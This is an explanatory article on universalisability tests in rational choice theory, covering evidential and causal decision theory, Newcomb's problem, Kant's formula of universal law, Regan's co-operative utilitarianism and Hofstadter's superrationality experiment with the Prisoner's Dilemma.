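# Choosing by a universalisability test in decision theory

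## Background on acts, policies and expected utility

In the theory of rational choice, an agent applies a universalisability test by working out which method of deciding it would endorse for everyone in its situation, and then following that method itself. Moral philosophers have long argued over tests of this kind. Decision theorists study how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will bring. Some of them use such a test for a different purpose, because they think it identifies the choice that best serves the agent's own goals, whatever they are.

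*Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* illustrates the question with a voting example. Molly wants Stephen rather than Leopold to become president because she thinks Stephen will do more for general welfare. Getting to the polls is inconvenient, and a single vote is very unlikely to decide the election. If she stays at home, she saves time and the result will almost certainly be the same. But Stephen's other supporters can reason the same way, and if enough of them stay at home, he may lose. Molly would tell them all to vote. Should she do what she would tell everyone in her position to do, even when doing otherwise would serve her better now?

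### Utility, probability and expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Instrumental rationality concerns the pursuit of ends, whatever they are. The theory distinguishes acts (what the agent can do), states (facts outside the agent's control that affect how things turn out) and outcomes (what results from an act in a state). A utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and a rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility.

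*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and walks dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

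The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the walker minds getting wet less, and the utilities become 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The ranking of outcomes is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

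The theory does not require selfish preferences. Molly's utilities already include the welfare of her fellow citizens, and staying at home can still have the higher expected utility because her vote has so little chance of changing the outcome.

### Acts, policies and decision procedures

An act is one option taken on one occasion, such as carrying an umbrella this morning. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every state of information the agent might be in, such as "carry the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it". *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) similarly defines policies as mappings from observations to actions. A decision procedure is the method by which an agent gets from its beliefs and goals to an act. Two walkers can have the same policy but different procedures if one calculates expected utilities and the other copies a prudent neighbour.

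In ordinary cases it makes no difference whether the agent evaluates acts or policies. Give the walker a perfectly reliable forecast and the original utilities. Four policies are available:

- carry the umbrella only when the forecast is rain: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7
- always carry it: 5
- never carry it: 4
- carry it only when the forecast is dry: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2

A walker who ignores policies, waits for the forecast and then picks the better act still follows the policy worth 7. Choosing acts and choosing policies give the same result here because neither the weather nor the forecast depends on the walker's habits. The results can differ when something does depend on the rule the agent follows, for instance because someone has predicted what the agent will do.

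There are also reasons unrelated to prediction for thinking in general terms. *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (Nozick 1991) describes principles as grouping actions so that the agent treats linked ones alike. Nozick's example is a judge who looks for an acceptable general principle that fits past cases and also yields the result she favours in the present one. If she cannot find one, she has some reason to reconsider. This reason is not conclusive, because she may have missed the right principle, or a few correct judgments may fall under no principle at all. Not every resemblance between two choices calls for like treatment. Nozick observed that someone who sees films two weeks in a row need not choose both on a similar basis.

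Many causal decision theorists resist evaluating anything larger than a single act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a common view on which the principle of maximising utility applies only to options that an agent can adopt immediately, at will. A sequence of choices is not such an option, because the agent can carry it out only by making each choice when its time comes. The sequence is rational if the choices in it are. The same objection seems to apply to a policy that covers later occasions, or occasions that may never arise.

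### The evidential and causal formulas

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student decides not to study for an exam because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat passing as independent of what he does, when studying makes passing more likely. An expected-utility calculation therefore has to use the probability of each state *if the agent performs the act*, and the two leading theories interpret that "if" differently.

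Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. For an act *a* and states *s*:

EU<sub>EDT</sub>(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> Pr(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability given that the agent does *a* times the utility of doing *a* in that state. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the act that would be the best news about how things are.

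Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual:

EU<sub>CDT</sub>(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> Pr(*a* □→ *s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

The expression *a* □→ *s* means "if the agent were to do *a*, *s* would obtain", read causally. Where the act has no influence on the state, the probability of *a* □→ *s* is the probability of *s*. The agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Other versions of CDT use different notation. David Lewis's version, for example, averages over "dependency hypotheses", complete specifications of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on its present acts.

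The formulas agree in the umbrella example because carrying an umbrella neither causes dry weather nor is evidence of it. They can disagree when an act is evidence for a state that it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known disagreement comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). Nozick described the prediction only as almost certainly correct, while Yudkowsky and Soares give a numerical probability that it is correct.

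An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She made her prediction and left before the agent's choice. For simplicity, each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

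| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT weights these outcomes by what each choice indicates about the prediction:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the expected value of one-boxing as $999,000 here, but give it as $990,000 a little later.) With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

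Under CDT, the agent's choice cannot affect the prediction, which has already been made. Let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *q*. Even an agent who is 99% sure that the box is full takes both boxes, because two-boxing is worth $991,000 and one-boxing is worth $990,000.

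A causal calculation that uses fixed probabilities has to use states that the act cannot influence. Lewis ensures this by restricting the states to dependency hypotheses. The states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" don't meet this requirement, because the agent's choice helps to determine which of them obtains. If the predictor expected one-boxing, taking both boxes makes the prediction wrong. The causal theorist therefore cannot use these states and weight the payoffs by 0.99 and 0.01, which would give the evidential answer of $990,000 and $11,000 again.

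The case for one-boxing weakens if every correlation counts. Suppose people who take a daily multivitamin get less kidney disease, but only because a genetic predisposition both protects them and leads them to take vitamins. In the version in *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, good health has utility 10 and disease has utility 1, and buying vitamins lowers either by 1. The probability of having the predisposition is 0.6 given that one takes vitamins and 0.4 given that one does not. Under EDT, taking them has expected utility 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 and not taking them has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, so EDT favours buying vitamins even though they do not improve one's health. Under CDT, not buying them is better by 1 whatever one's genes. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* reports that most philosophers side with CDT here, though the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem: an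 attractive act is evidence of a bad outcome that it does not cause. Anyone who wants to take one box and also skip the vitamins has to explain why a predictor differs from a gene. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the predictor, unlike the gene, has modelled the agent's reasoning.

Philosophers dispute what EDT advises here, despite the arithmetic. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its own acts, and without those probabilities the usual definition of Pr(*s* | *a*) cannot be applied. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires already has the evidence that its choice would supply about the prediction, so EDT recommends two-boxing as well. Lewis, among others, replied that some agents lack such self-knowledge and still need advice. The $990,000 figure applies to an agent whose choice still gives it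 evidence about the prediction.

In Newcomb's problem, an act can also be evaluated separately from the disposition behind it. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes her prediction, because the disposition causes her to fill the box. But the theorist can still hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose. One-boxers tend to leave with more money, but on this view that is because the predictor rewards irrationality.

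### What a universalisability test changes

EDT and CDT both recommend the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. James Joyce, whose representation theorem covers both theories, attributed their difference to the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent evaluates its acts. In EDT every evidential dependency between act and state is relevant, while in CDT only causal dependencies are.

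A defender of a universalisability test can therefore keep the utilities, the probabilities and the weighted sum, but use them to evaluate a policy or a decision procedure, together with whatever varies with it, instead of a single act with everyone else's conduct held fixed. Functional decision theory (FDT) is an expected-utility theory of this kind. Under FDT, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would be best wherever that procedure or one like it is run. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* still evaluates acts, but counts links between agents' decision procedures among an act's consequences.

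An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter to Molly. Suppose Stephen's victory is worth 1,000 to her and the trip to the polls is worth −1, ignoring other people's inconvenience. If she counts only her own vote, and it raises his chances by one in 100,000, voting is worth 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. If she evaluates a way of deciding that she shares with many of his supporters, and their turnout together raises his chances by ten percentage points, voting is worth 100 − 1 = 99. Her preferences and her rule for combining them with probabilities are the same in both calculations. The dispute is over whether she is entitled to count the other votes.

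A defender of the universalisability test has to say whether it is meant to advise each agent or to choose for all of them at once, why similar reasoners' choices should be considered together, and how an agent would compute the best policy. She also has to say who counts as similar and what to do when agents' positions differ. Finally, she has to say whether the verdict still binds an agent who has learned the facts, how much weight regret deserves, and whether a decision theory must recommend itself.

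## Advising each agent or choosing for all at once

Someone who asks what to recommend to everyone in her situation may be asking whether her reason for acting is equally good for each of them, or what would happen if they all acted on it. Molly can accept that each of Stephen's supporters has as good a reason as she has to skip an inconvenient trip to the polls, and still be alarmed at the thought of them all staying at home.

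### Universal applicability

Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, held that if a kind of conduct is right for one person and wrong for another, the two cases must differ in more than who the people are. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* recounts that R. M. Hare built on this idea in the 1950s and brought the word "universalisability" into ethics for it. The idea requires universal applicability, meaning that what is right for one agent is right for any agent in the same situation.

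This requirement is easy to satisfy, because a "situation" can include so much. Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, counts the agent's character, other people's behaviour and the available consequences among the circumstances, and allows that they may be so specific that nobody else is likely to face them. The requirement also applies to each person separately. If it is right for one bystander to swim out to a child in trouble, it is right for any bystander in the same position. It does not follow that they should all swim out, since a crowd of rescuers would get in one another's way.

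Causal decision theory meets the requirement of universal applicability. Its argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem does not depend on who is choosing, so a causal decision theorist gives the same advice to everyone who faces the boxes, herself included. An evidential decision theorist can just as consistently advise everyone to take one box, so the requirement cannot settle the dispute between them.

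Act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, also meets the requirement. Hare later claimed that universalising our prescriptions generates utilitarianism. But he combined universal applicability with a criterion about satisfying the preferences of everyone affected, and much of the utilitarian content comes from that criterion.

### Universal practice

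The philosopher Marcus Singer defended a more demanding principle, which he called the generalisation argument. Under this principle, no one ought to do something if the consequences of everyone doing it would be disastrous or undesirable. He thought it lay behind familiar complaints such as "What would happen if no one voted?" The argument relies on universal practice, the supposition that everyone in the class actually does the thing being tested.

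Advising each agent and choosing for all at once differ in logical scope. Let M*x* mean that agent *x* acts on principle M, and let C be whatever criterion M must satisfy, such as producing at least as much good as any alternative. □ means "in every possible situation" and ∀*x* means "for every agent *x*".

- Universal applicability: □ ∀*x* C(M*x*)
- Universal practice: □ C(∀*x* M*x*)

Universal applicability requires that each agent's acting on M satisfy the criterion, whatever the others are doing. Universal practice applies the criterion once, to everyone's acting on M together. The two tests agree if each person's act does the same amount of good or harm regardless of what others do, because the total is then the effect of one act multiplied by the number of people. They can disagree when an act's effect depends on how many others do the same, so only universal practice can overturn the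 advice of a theory that evaluates acts one at a time.

A universalisability test sometimes overturns good advice. It is usually permissible to sit in a particular canoe, but the canoe would sink if everybody sat in it at once. Complete pacifism does little harm in a world of pacifists, but a lone pacifist among aggressors may be unable to protect innocent people. "Always drive on the left" and "always drive on the right" each work well if everyone follows them, so a driver who has only this test to go by could pick either rule in any country. More detailed rules, such as "drive on whichever side is customary here", avoid some of these results, and some rule consequentialists imagine less than full compliance. Singer's argument doesn't specify what we should imagine everyone doing.

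The same question arises in Newcomb's problem. One player's choice has no effect on another player's boxes, so adding more players changes nothing. If we imagine everyone taking one box while the predictions stay as they are, each player gets $1,000 less than by taking both. One-boxing does better only if we also imagine that the predictor expected it. A defender of one-boxing who appeals to universal practice has to justify changing the predictions as well as the choices.

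### Kant's formula of universal law

Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law also involves universal practice. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, and the formula permits acting only on a maxim that one can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim fails if it cannot be conceived as a universal law, or if it can be conceived but not willed as one because its universal practice would frustrate ends that the agent is bound to have.

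False promising is the standard example of a maxim that cannot be conceived as a law. If everyone made false promises, nobody would trust a promise, but a false promiser relies on being trusted. A maxim of never helping people in need can be conceived as a law, but an agent who will sometimes need help herself cannot consistently will it as one.

John Stuart Mill thought that Kant had appealed to consequences without admitting it. He argued that Kant had shown only that nobody would choose the results of everyone adopting immoral rules, not that their adopting them would involve a contradiction. Onora O'Neill, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in ethics* (1998), replies that Kant was making a claim about what can be willed for all. The false promiser wants others to keep their promises while making an exception of himself, and he cannot will both that exception and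 its universal adoption. Kant's derivation does not refer to anyone's happiness, desires or consent. O'Neill adds that philosophers still dispute whether such a formal principle can yield specific duties.

A decision theorist who asks which policy would have the highest expected utility if everyone followed it is asking a different question from Kant's. Her answer depends on how good the results are, and a small change in the payoffs can reverse it. Kant's formula rules out some maxims but doesn't rank the rest. Driving on the left and driving on the right both pass, for instance, and would still pass if one side were slightly safer. Some of Kant's defenders turn in such cases to his formula of humanity, which requires respect for persons in each act, whatever other people do.

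### Two agents who want the same outcome

Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) examines how advice to each agent can differ from the best choice for all, even without a conflict of interest. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or leave it alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers give the value of the whole outcome, so the agents have no separate payoffs to compete over.

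| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences in the circumstances, which include what the other agent does. If Poof pushes, Whiff should push too, because the outcome is then worth 10 instead of 0. If Poof does not push, Whiff should not push either, because the outcome is then worth 6 instead of 0. The same reasoning applies to Poof. So both act rightly if both push, and also if neither does, though the outcome is then worth 4 units less than if both had pushed.

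Regan stated the theory in terms of the facts, but the problem remains when the agents are uncertain. Let *p* be Whiff's probability that Poof will push. Pushing has an expected utility of 10*p* and not pushing has 6(1 − *p*), so Whiff should push only if *p* is above 0.375. Two agents who each give the other a 30% chance of pushing will both refrain, since not pushing is worth 4.2 and pushing is worth 3.

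Act utilitarianism never rules out the best joint pattern in a case like this. If one agent could improve on that pattern by changing her own act, it would not be the best. Regan concluded that the best collective result requires everyone to act rightly by the act-utilitarian standard, but that their doing so does not guarantee it. When agents have different goals, advising each to pursue her own can rule out the best joint pattern, as in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

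Some act utilitarians thought that Whiff and Poof would obviously both push. J. L. Mackie argued that rational and well-meaning people who knew this about each other would choose the acts that led to the highest total. Regan agreed that it may be obvious what they should do, but pointed out that this does not follow from the act-utilitarian principle, which they satisfy equally well if neither pushes.

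An appeal to symmetry does not rescue the principle either. The appeal is that two agents in identical positions must receive identical advice, and that the best identical advice is to push. Regan changed the payoffs so that the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does, which means the best result requires the agents to act differently. J. J. C. Smart suggested that in such a case each should adopt the randomised strategy that would be best for all to adopt. With these figures each would push with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 3.2, which is more than the 3 they get by both pushing for certain but less than 4.

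Another proposal is that Whiff, knowing nothing about Poof, should treat Poof's two acts as equally likely. In the original case this leads both to push, since pushing is then worth 5 and not pushing is worth 3. But this success is accidental. If the outcome were worth 5 instead of 0 when Whiff alone pushes, the same method would lead Whiff to push (7.5 against 3) and Poof to refrain (5.5 against 5). They would end up with 5, which is worse than if neither had pushed.

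Whiff might instead reason that Poof is an act utilitarian, so Poof will push if Whiff pushes and refrain if Whiff refrains. Regan objected that Whiff would then be assuming that Poof's act depends on Whiff's. Poof may do what act utilitarianism requires given what Whiff actually does, yet might not have done so if Whiff had acted differently. If both agents were certain to respond correctly to each other, each one's choice would determine the other's and be determined by it, which Regan found paradoxical.

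### What purely act-directed theories cannot guarantee

Suppose Whiff follows the best universal rule instead. The best outcome comes from both agents pushing, so a rule that ignores what the other agent does requires each of them to push. If both obey, the outcome is worth 10. If only Whiff obeys, it is worth 0, when Whiff could have secured 6 by not pushing. The best rule for everyone to follow may therefore be very bad for one person to follow alone.

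Adding conditions to the rules does not solve this. "Push if the other pushes, otherwise don't" protects Whiff, but both also obey it if neither pushes. Regan also considered telling Whiff to push only if Poof does, while telling Poof to push regardless. Both can obey those instructions only by pushing, so if everyone obeys, the result is the same as when both are told to push regardless. Yet the two sets of instructions disagree about what Whiff should do if Poof doesn't push. Asking which set would be best if everyone obeyed cannot settle this, because Poof would be disobeying both.

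Regan proved that the difficulty affects a whole class of theories. He called a theory "exclusively act-oriented" if, roughly, it picks out one or more of the available acts in each situation and an agent satisfies it by doing any of them, however she reached her decision. We might want such a theory to guarantee two things: that anyone who satisfies it produces the best consequences she can in her circumstances, and that if everyone satisfies it, they produce the best consequences they can as a group. The proof that it cannot guarantee both uses the original two-button case:

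- Suppose the theory guarantees the best individual results. When Poof does not push, it cannot permit Whiff to push, because that would produce 0 instead of 6.
- The theory must permit some act, so it permits Whiff only to leave the button alone. By the same reasoning, when Whiff does not push, it permits Poof only to leave his alone.
- If neither pushes, then, both agents satisfy the theory. They produce 6 when they could have produced 10, so the theory does not guarantee the best collective results.

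The proof does not apply to theories that require something besides the right act, such as a particular way of deciding. But a decision procedure that avoids the problem has to do more than identify the act-utilitarian choice, which is the best act given what everyone else does. The two agents could both correctly apply an infallible method for finding that choice and still not push.

### Co-operating with whoever is willing

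Under Regan's alternative, co-operative utilitarianism, an agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences, then does her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group behaves. If Poof is a co-operator, both push and produce 10. If Poof is selfish and does not push, Whiff does not push either, and the result is 6. Regan argued that those who satisfy the theory, however few, always produce the best results available to them as a group.

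For Regan, co-operation depends on the agents' motives and beliefs as well as their acts. Suppose Poof cares only about himself and pushes because he mistakenly thinks it will benefit him. If Whiff pushes too, they achieve 10, but they have not co-operated. Each co-operator must want the shared outcome, understand the basic structure of the case and recognise that the others do too. These beliefs could continue without end (Whiff believes that Poof believes that Whiff understands, and so on), but Regan required only a few correct beliefs at the lower levels and no false ones higher up.

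Regan's proposal seems circular, because Whiff has to know whether Poof is co-operating, which depends partly on whether Poof has recognised Whiff as a co-operator. Jonathan Harrison had dismissed a similar proposal by Roy Harrod as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan devoted two chapters and an appendix to arguing that his own is coherent. He conceded that his account of the best consequences leaves out any side effects of using the required procedure, but he thought this damaged his case only slightly.

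*Consequentialism and Coordination Problems* (Portmore 2013) describes the choice between theories as a choice about how to regard other agents. One option is to treat them as forces of nature and predict their behaviour as one would predict a hurricane's path. Another is always to treat them as available for co-operation and do one's part in the best possible pattern. Portmore argues that each is right only some of the time. For example, a driver behind a slow truck will keep her job only if she accelerates and changes lanes. She is angry and intends to ram the truck, so if she accelerates, she will not turn the wheel. It would be absurd for her to treat her hands as a force of nature and conclude that she should not accelerate, because she could instead form the intention to change lanes, and would then both accelerate and turn the wheel. Whiff has no such control over a Poof who refuses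 to push. For Portmore, whether an agent should rely on another act depends on whether she can ensure that it happens, for instance by having the right attitudes.

The comparison with natural forces is misleading for another reason. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, observes that an agent's options often depend on what other rational, moral agents will do, which depends in part on what they think they ought to do. Moral reasons therefore help shape the circumstances each agent responds to. Because altruists who all follow individual reasons often do worse than those who ask what they should do as a team, Hayward argues that utilitarians should accept both individual and team reasons as fundamental. That leaves the problem of what to do when the two conflict.

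### Harsanyi's joint choice of a strategy

The economist John Harsanyi used game theory to state a joint-choice version of utilitarianism. In his account, act and rule utilitarians both maximise social utility. An act utilitarian takes the strategies of all other utilitarians as given, while a rule utilitarian assumes that all utilitarians will use the same strategy, and so treats their choices as varying with her own. The joint choice includes only people who accept the theory, so she does not have to assume that criminals will follow it too.

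In Harsanyi's voting example, 1,000 people all favour a very desirable measure, which will pass only if they all vote for it. Voting is slightly inconvenient, and they cannot communicate. Harsanyi claimed that act utilitarians would vote only if they were reasonably sure that all the others would, so the measure would probably fail. Rule utilitarians would compare what happens if everyone votes with what happens if everyone stays at home, and they would all vote.

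The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes this in a blog post, *Consequentialism and voting*. Suppose that the measure is worth 2,000 units in total and that each person who votes loses 1. If everyone votes, the group gains 1,000. One more vote gains 1,999 if the other 999 people vote, and loses 1 if any of them stay at home. If *r* is the probability that all the others vote, voting is the better act whenever 1,999*r* − (1 − *r*) > 0. This holds whenever *r* is greater than 1 in 2,000, which is far below being "reasonably sure". Schwarz adds that if there is more than a 50% chance that someone will forget or fall ill, a group that always votes will do worse on average than a group that never does. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians could take that risk into account and choose to stay at home as well.

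The calculation corrects Harsanyi's threshold, but act utilitarians still have no guarantee of a good result. If everyone is certain that the others will stay at home, staying at home is the right act for each. A commenter on the post found another case, where everyone votes with the same probability and nobody has a reason to change it. With Schwarz's figures, that probability is about 99.2%. Around 992 people go to the trouble of voting each time, but all 1,000 vote only about once in 2,000 elections, so the group does far worse than if nobody ever voted. Making the measure more valuable lowers this voting probability. Schwarz replied that he was tempted to require rational agents to aim for the best stable pattern, but he acknowledged that standard decision theory has no such requirement. Such a requirement would play much the same role as Harsanyi's assumption that utilitarians choose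 together.

### From prescribing for everyone to caring what everyone does

Pettit's argument might seem to turn universal applicability into a concern with collective results. Suppose that a pacifist judges it right to refrain from violence, and right for anyone else in her circumstances to refrain too. Pettit argues that judging an act right involves accepting that there is a reason to prefer that it be done. The pacifist therefore has a reason to prefer that she refrain, and the same kind of reason to prefer that each other person does. But these preferences can conflict, because threatening violence may be the best way to stop many others from using it. If she still refrains in that case, she seems to give herself a special status that universalisability was supposed to exclude. Pettit concludes that the pacifist is under pressure to promote non-violence overall, even by being violent.

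She can avoid this by making "right" relative to the agent. It is then right-for-her that she refrain and right-for-him that he refrain, but it need not be right-for-her that he refrain. Pettit grants that this is consistent, but he thinks it has a considerable drawback, because moral justification no longer appeals to values that people share. Agents would understand one another only as patriots of different countries do, each recognising that the other has a devotion like his own, but to a different country.

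James Dreier replies differently. On his account, judging promise-keeping right gives someone a reason to want to be a promise-keeper herself, but not necessarily a reason to want others to keep their promises. Pettit objects that this only moves the relativity from the meaning of "right" to the inference from what is right to what one has reason to prefer.

This drawback matters little in decision theory, whatever its force in ethics, because advice there is already relative to each agent's goals. Pettit himself gives "prudent" as an example of a word that works this way. A bookmaker can agree that a bet is rational for his customer and still hope that she doesn't place it. Similarly, a causal decision theorist can advise everyone to two-box without preferring that everyone does. The universal applicability of her advice therefore gives her no reason to evaluate all their choices together.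 She could have such a reason if they shared a goal, as Harsanyi's utilitarians do, or if her own choice were not independent of theirs.

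## The argument that similar reasoners will choose alike

An agent who cares only about her own payoff may still have a reason to consider other people's choices together with her own if those people reason as she does. Philosophers usually discuss this possibility using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

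### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

In the version in *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, Aomame and her psychological twin are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. We assume that each cares only about his or her own money. Aomame's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Aomame cooperates | $5 | $0 |
| Aomame defects | $10 | $1 |

The twin's payoffs follow the same pattern, so they get $5 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect.

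Under CDT, Aomame should defect. She cannot influence her twin, so the probability *q* that the twin cooperates is the same whatever she does. Cooperating is worth 5*q* dollars, and defecting is worth 10*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 9*q* dollars. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + 4*q* dollars, which is at least $1 for any *q*. This is a dominance argument, because defecting does better whether or not the twin cooperates, so Aomame doesn't need to know *q*. The twin reasons in the same way, so they end up with $1 each when they could have had $5 each.

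### The steps of the symmetry argument

The case for cooperating starts from the similarity of the players:

- The problem is symmetric. Both players have the same options, payoffs and information.
- Both players are rational, and each knows this about the other.
- Rationality determines a single answer to the problem.
- The players will therefore give the same answer, so either both will cooperate or both will defect.
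- Each player does better if both cooperate.
- Each player should therefore cooperate.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces this argument to Anatol Rapoport, who put it forward in 1966, and Lawrence Davis, who discussed it in 1977. As Howard states it, one player reasons that the other is very similar to himself and in the same situation, so the other will necessarily make the same decision, just as two good students will get the same answer to a sum. Rapoport did not press the argument strongly and later supported a different solution to the dilemma.

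A causal decision theorist can accept that the players will choose alike. On her view, defecting is the only rational choice, so two rational players will both defect and get $1 each. But she rejects the argument's last step, because even if Aomame and her twin will make the same choice, it does not follow that the twin would have chosen differently if Aomame had. The argument depends mainly on a further, unstated principle that an agent should choose whichever act belongs to the best outcome in which the players choose alike.

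The principle departs from ordinary game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because Aomame could gain another $5 by defecting alone. Fourny (2017) explains in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* that the symmetry argument considers only the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players do the same thing, and picks the best outcome there. This method works only for symmetric games, though Fourny proposes an extension to others.

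The premise that rationality determines a single answer is also open to doubt. If both acts were rational, two rational players could choose differently. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld replies that cooperating and defecting are unlikely to be exactly equally rational. But he prefers to argue from the similarity of the players' ways of deciding, which he considers more rigorous and more widely applicable. Similar players need not be rational or certain to choose alike.

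### How likely a match has to be

EDT can use an imperfect similarity. Let *p* be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as Aomame, whichever choice she makes. The expected payoffs in dollars are:

- cooperating: *p* × 5 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 5*p*
- defecting: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 10 = 10 − 9*p*

Cooperating is better when 5*p* > 10 − 9*p*, or when *p* is greater than 5/7 (about 71%). If a match is 90% likely, cooperating is worth $4.50 and defecting $1.90. If it is 60% likely, cooperating is worth $3.00 and defecting $4.60, so Aomame should defect according to both EDT and CDT.

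Using a single number assumes that the twin is as likely to match a cooperator as a defector. Let *a* be the probability that the twin cooperates given that Aomame does, and *b* the probability that the twin cooperates given that she defects. EDT recommends cooperating only if 5*a* > 1 + 9*b*. Suppose the twin is so generous that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.9. The twin is then certain to match Aomame if she cooperates, but EDT still recommends defecting, because defecting is worth $9.10 and cooperating only $5. For EDT to recommend cooperating, the twin must be much more likely to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects.

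### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

In 1983 the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty of his friends, as he recounts in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He asked each of them to telephone him with a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, which would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. *Scientific American* would pay the winnings. For each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If the players differed, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would therefore get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected. (These payoffs happen to give the same threshold of 5/7, since cooperating is worth 3*p* per opponent and defecting 5 − 4*p*.)

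In the letter, Hofstadter told the players to get as much money for themselves as they could, without trying to beat the others or consulting anyone. He expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six cooperators received $15 each.

Several defectors gave the dominance argument. One of them, Sidney Nagel, said he had lost sleep trying to justify cooperating, but that his choice would not affect anyone else's. The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports did not use the symmetry argument either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better with $3 gained by cooperating than with $10 gained by defecting. Another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and a third tossed a coin.

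Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, took himself to be typical, and predicted, very accurately, that six or seven players would cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn much more by defecting against that many cooperators, so he defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had used his own thinking as evidence about the others but stopped doing so in his final calculation. If one treats the number of other cooperators as fixed, defecting always earns more.

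The experiment is weak evidence about whether the argument is sound. The letter described the players as very bright and about equally so, but did not say that they would all decide by reason alone, which Hofstadter later wished he had added. The result does suggest that the argument's premises are hard to satisfy in practice. Twenty intelligent people with the same instructions did not settle on the same answer, so none of them could safely have assumed that the others would choose the same way.

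### Superrationality and doubt

Hofstadter called players who reason as he had hoped "superrational". Superrationality is the view that rational agents facing a symmetric problem should choose knowing that they will all choose alike. Each player must be rational, rely on the others to be rational, rely on them to rely on everyone else, and so on. Hofstadter thought players could cut this regress short. Once they see that their situation is symmetric and that reasoning will lead them all to the same choice, they need only ask which choice would be better for an individual if everyone made it.

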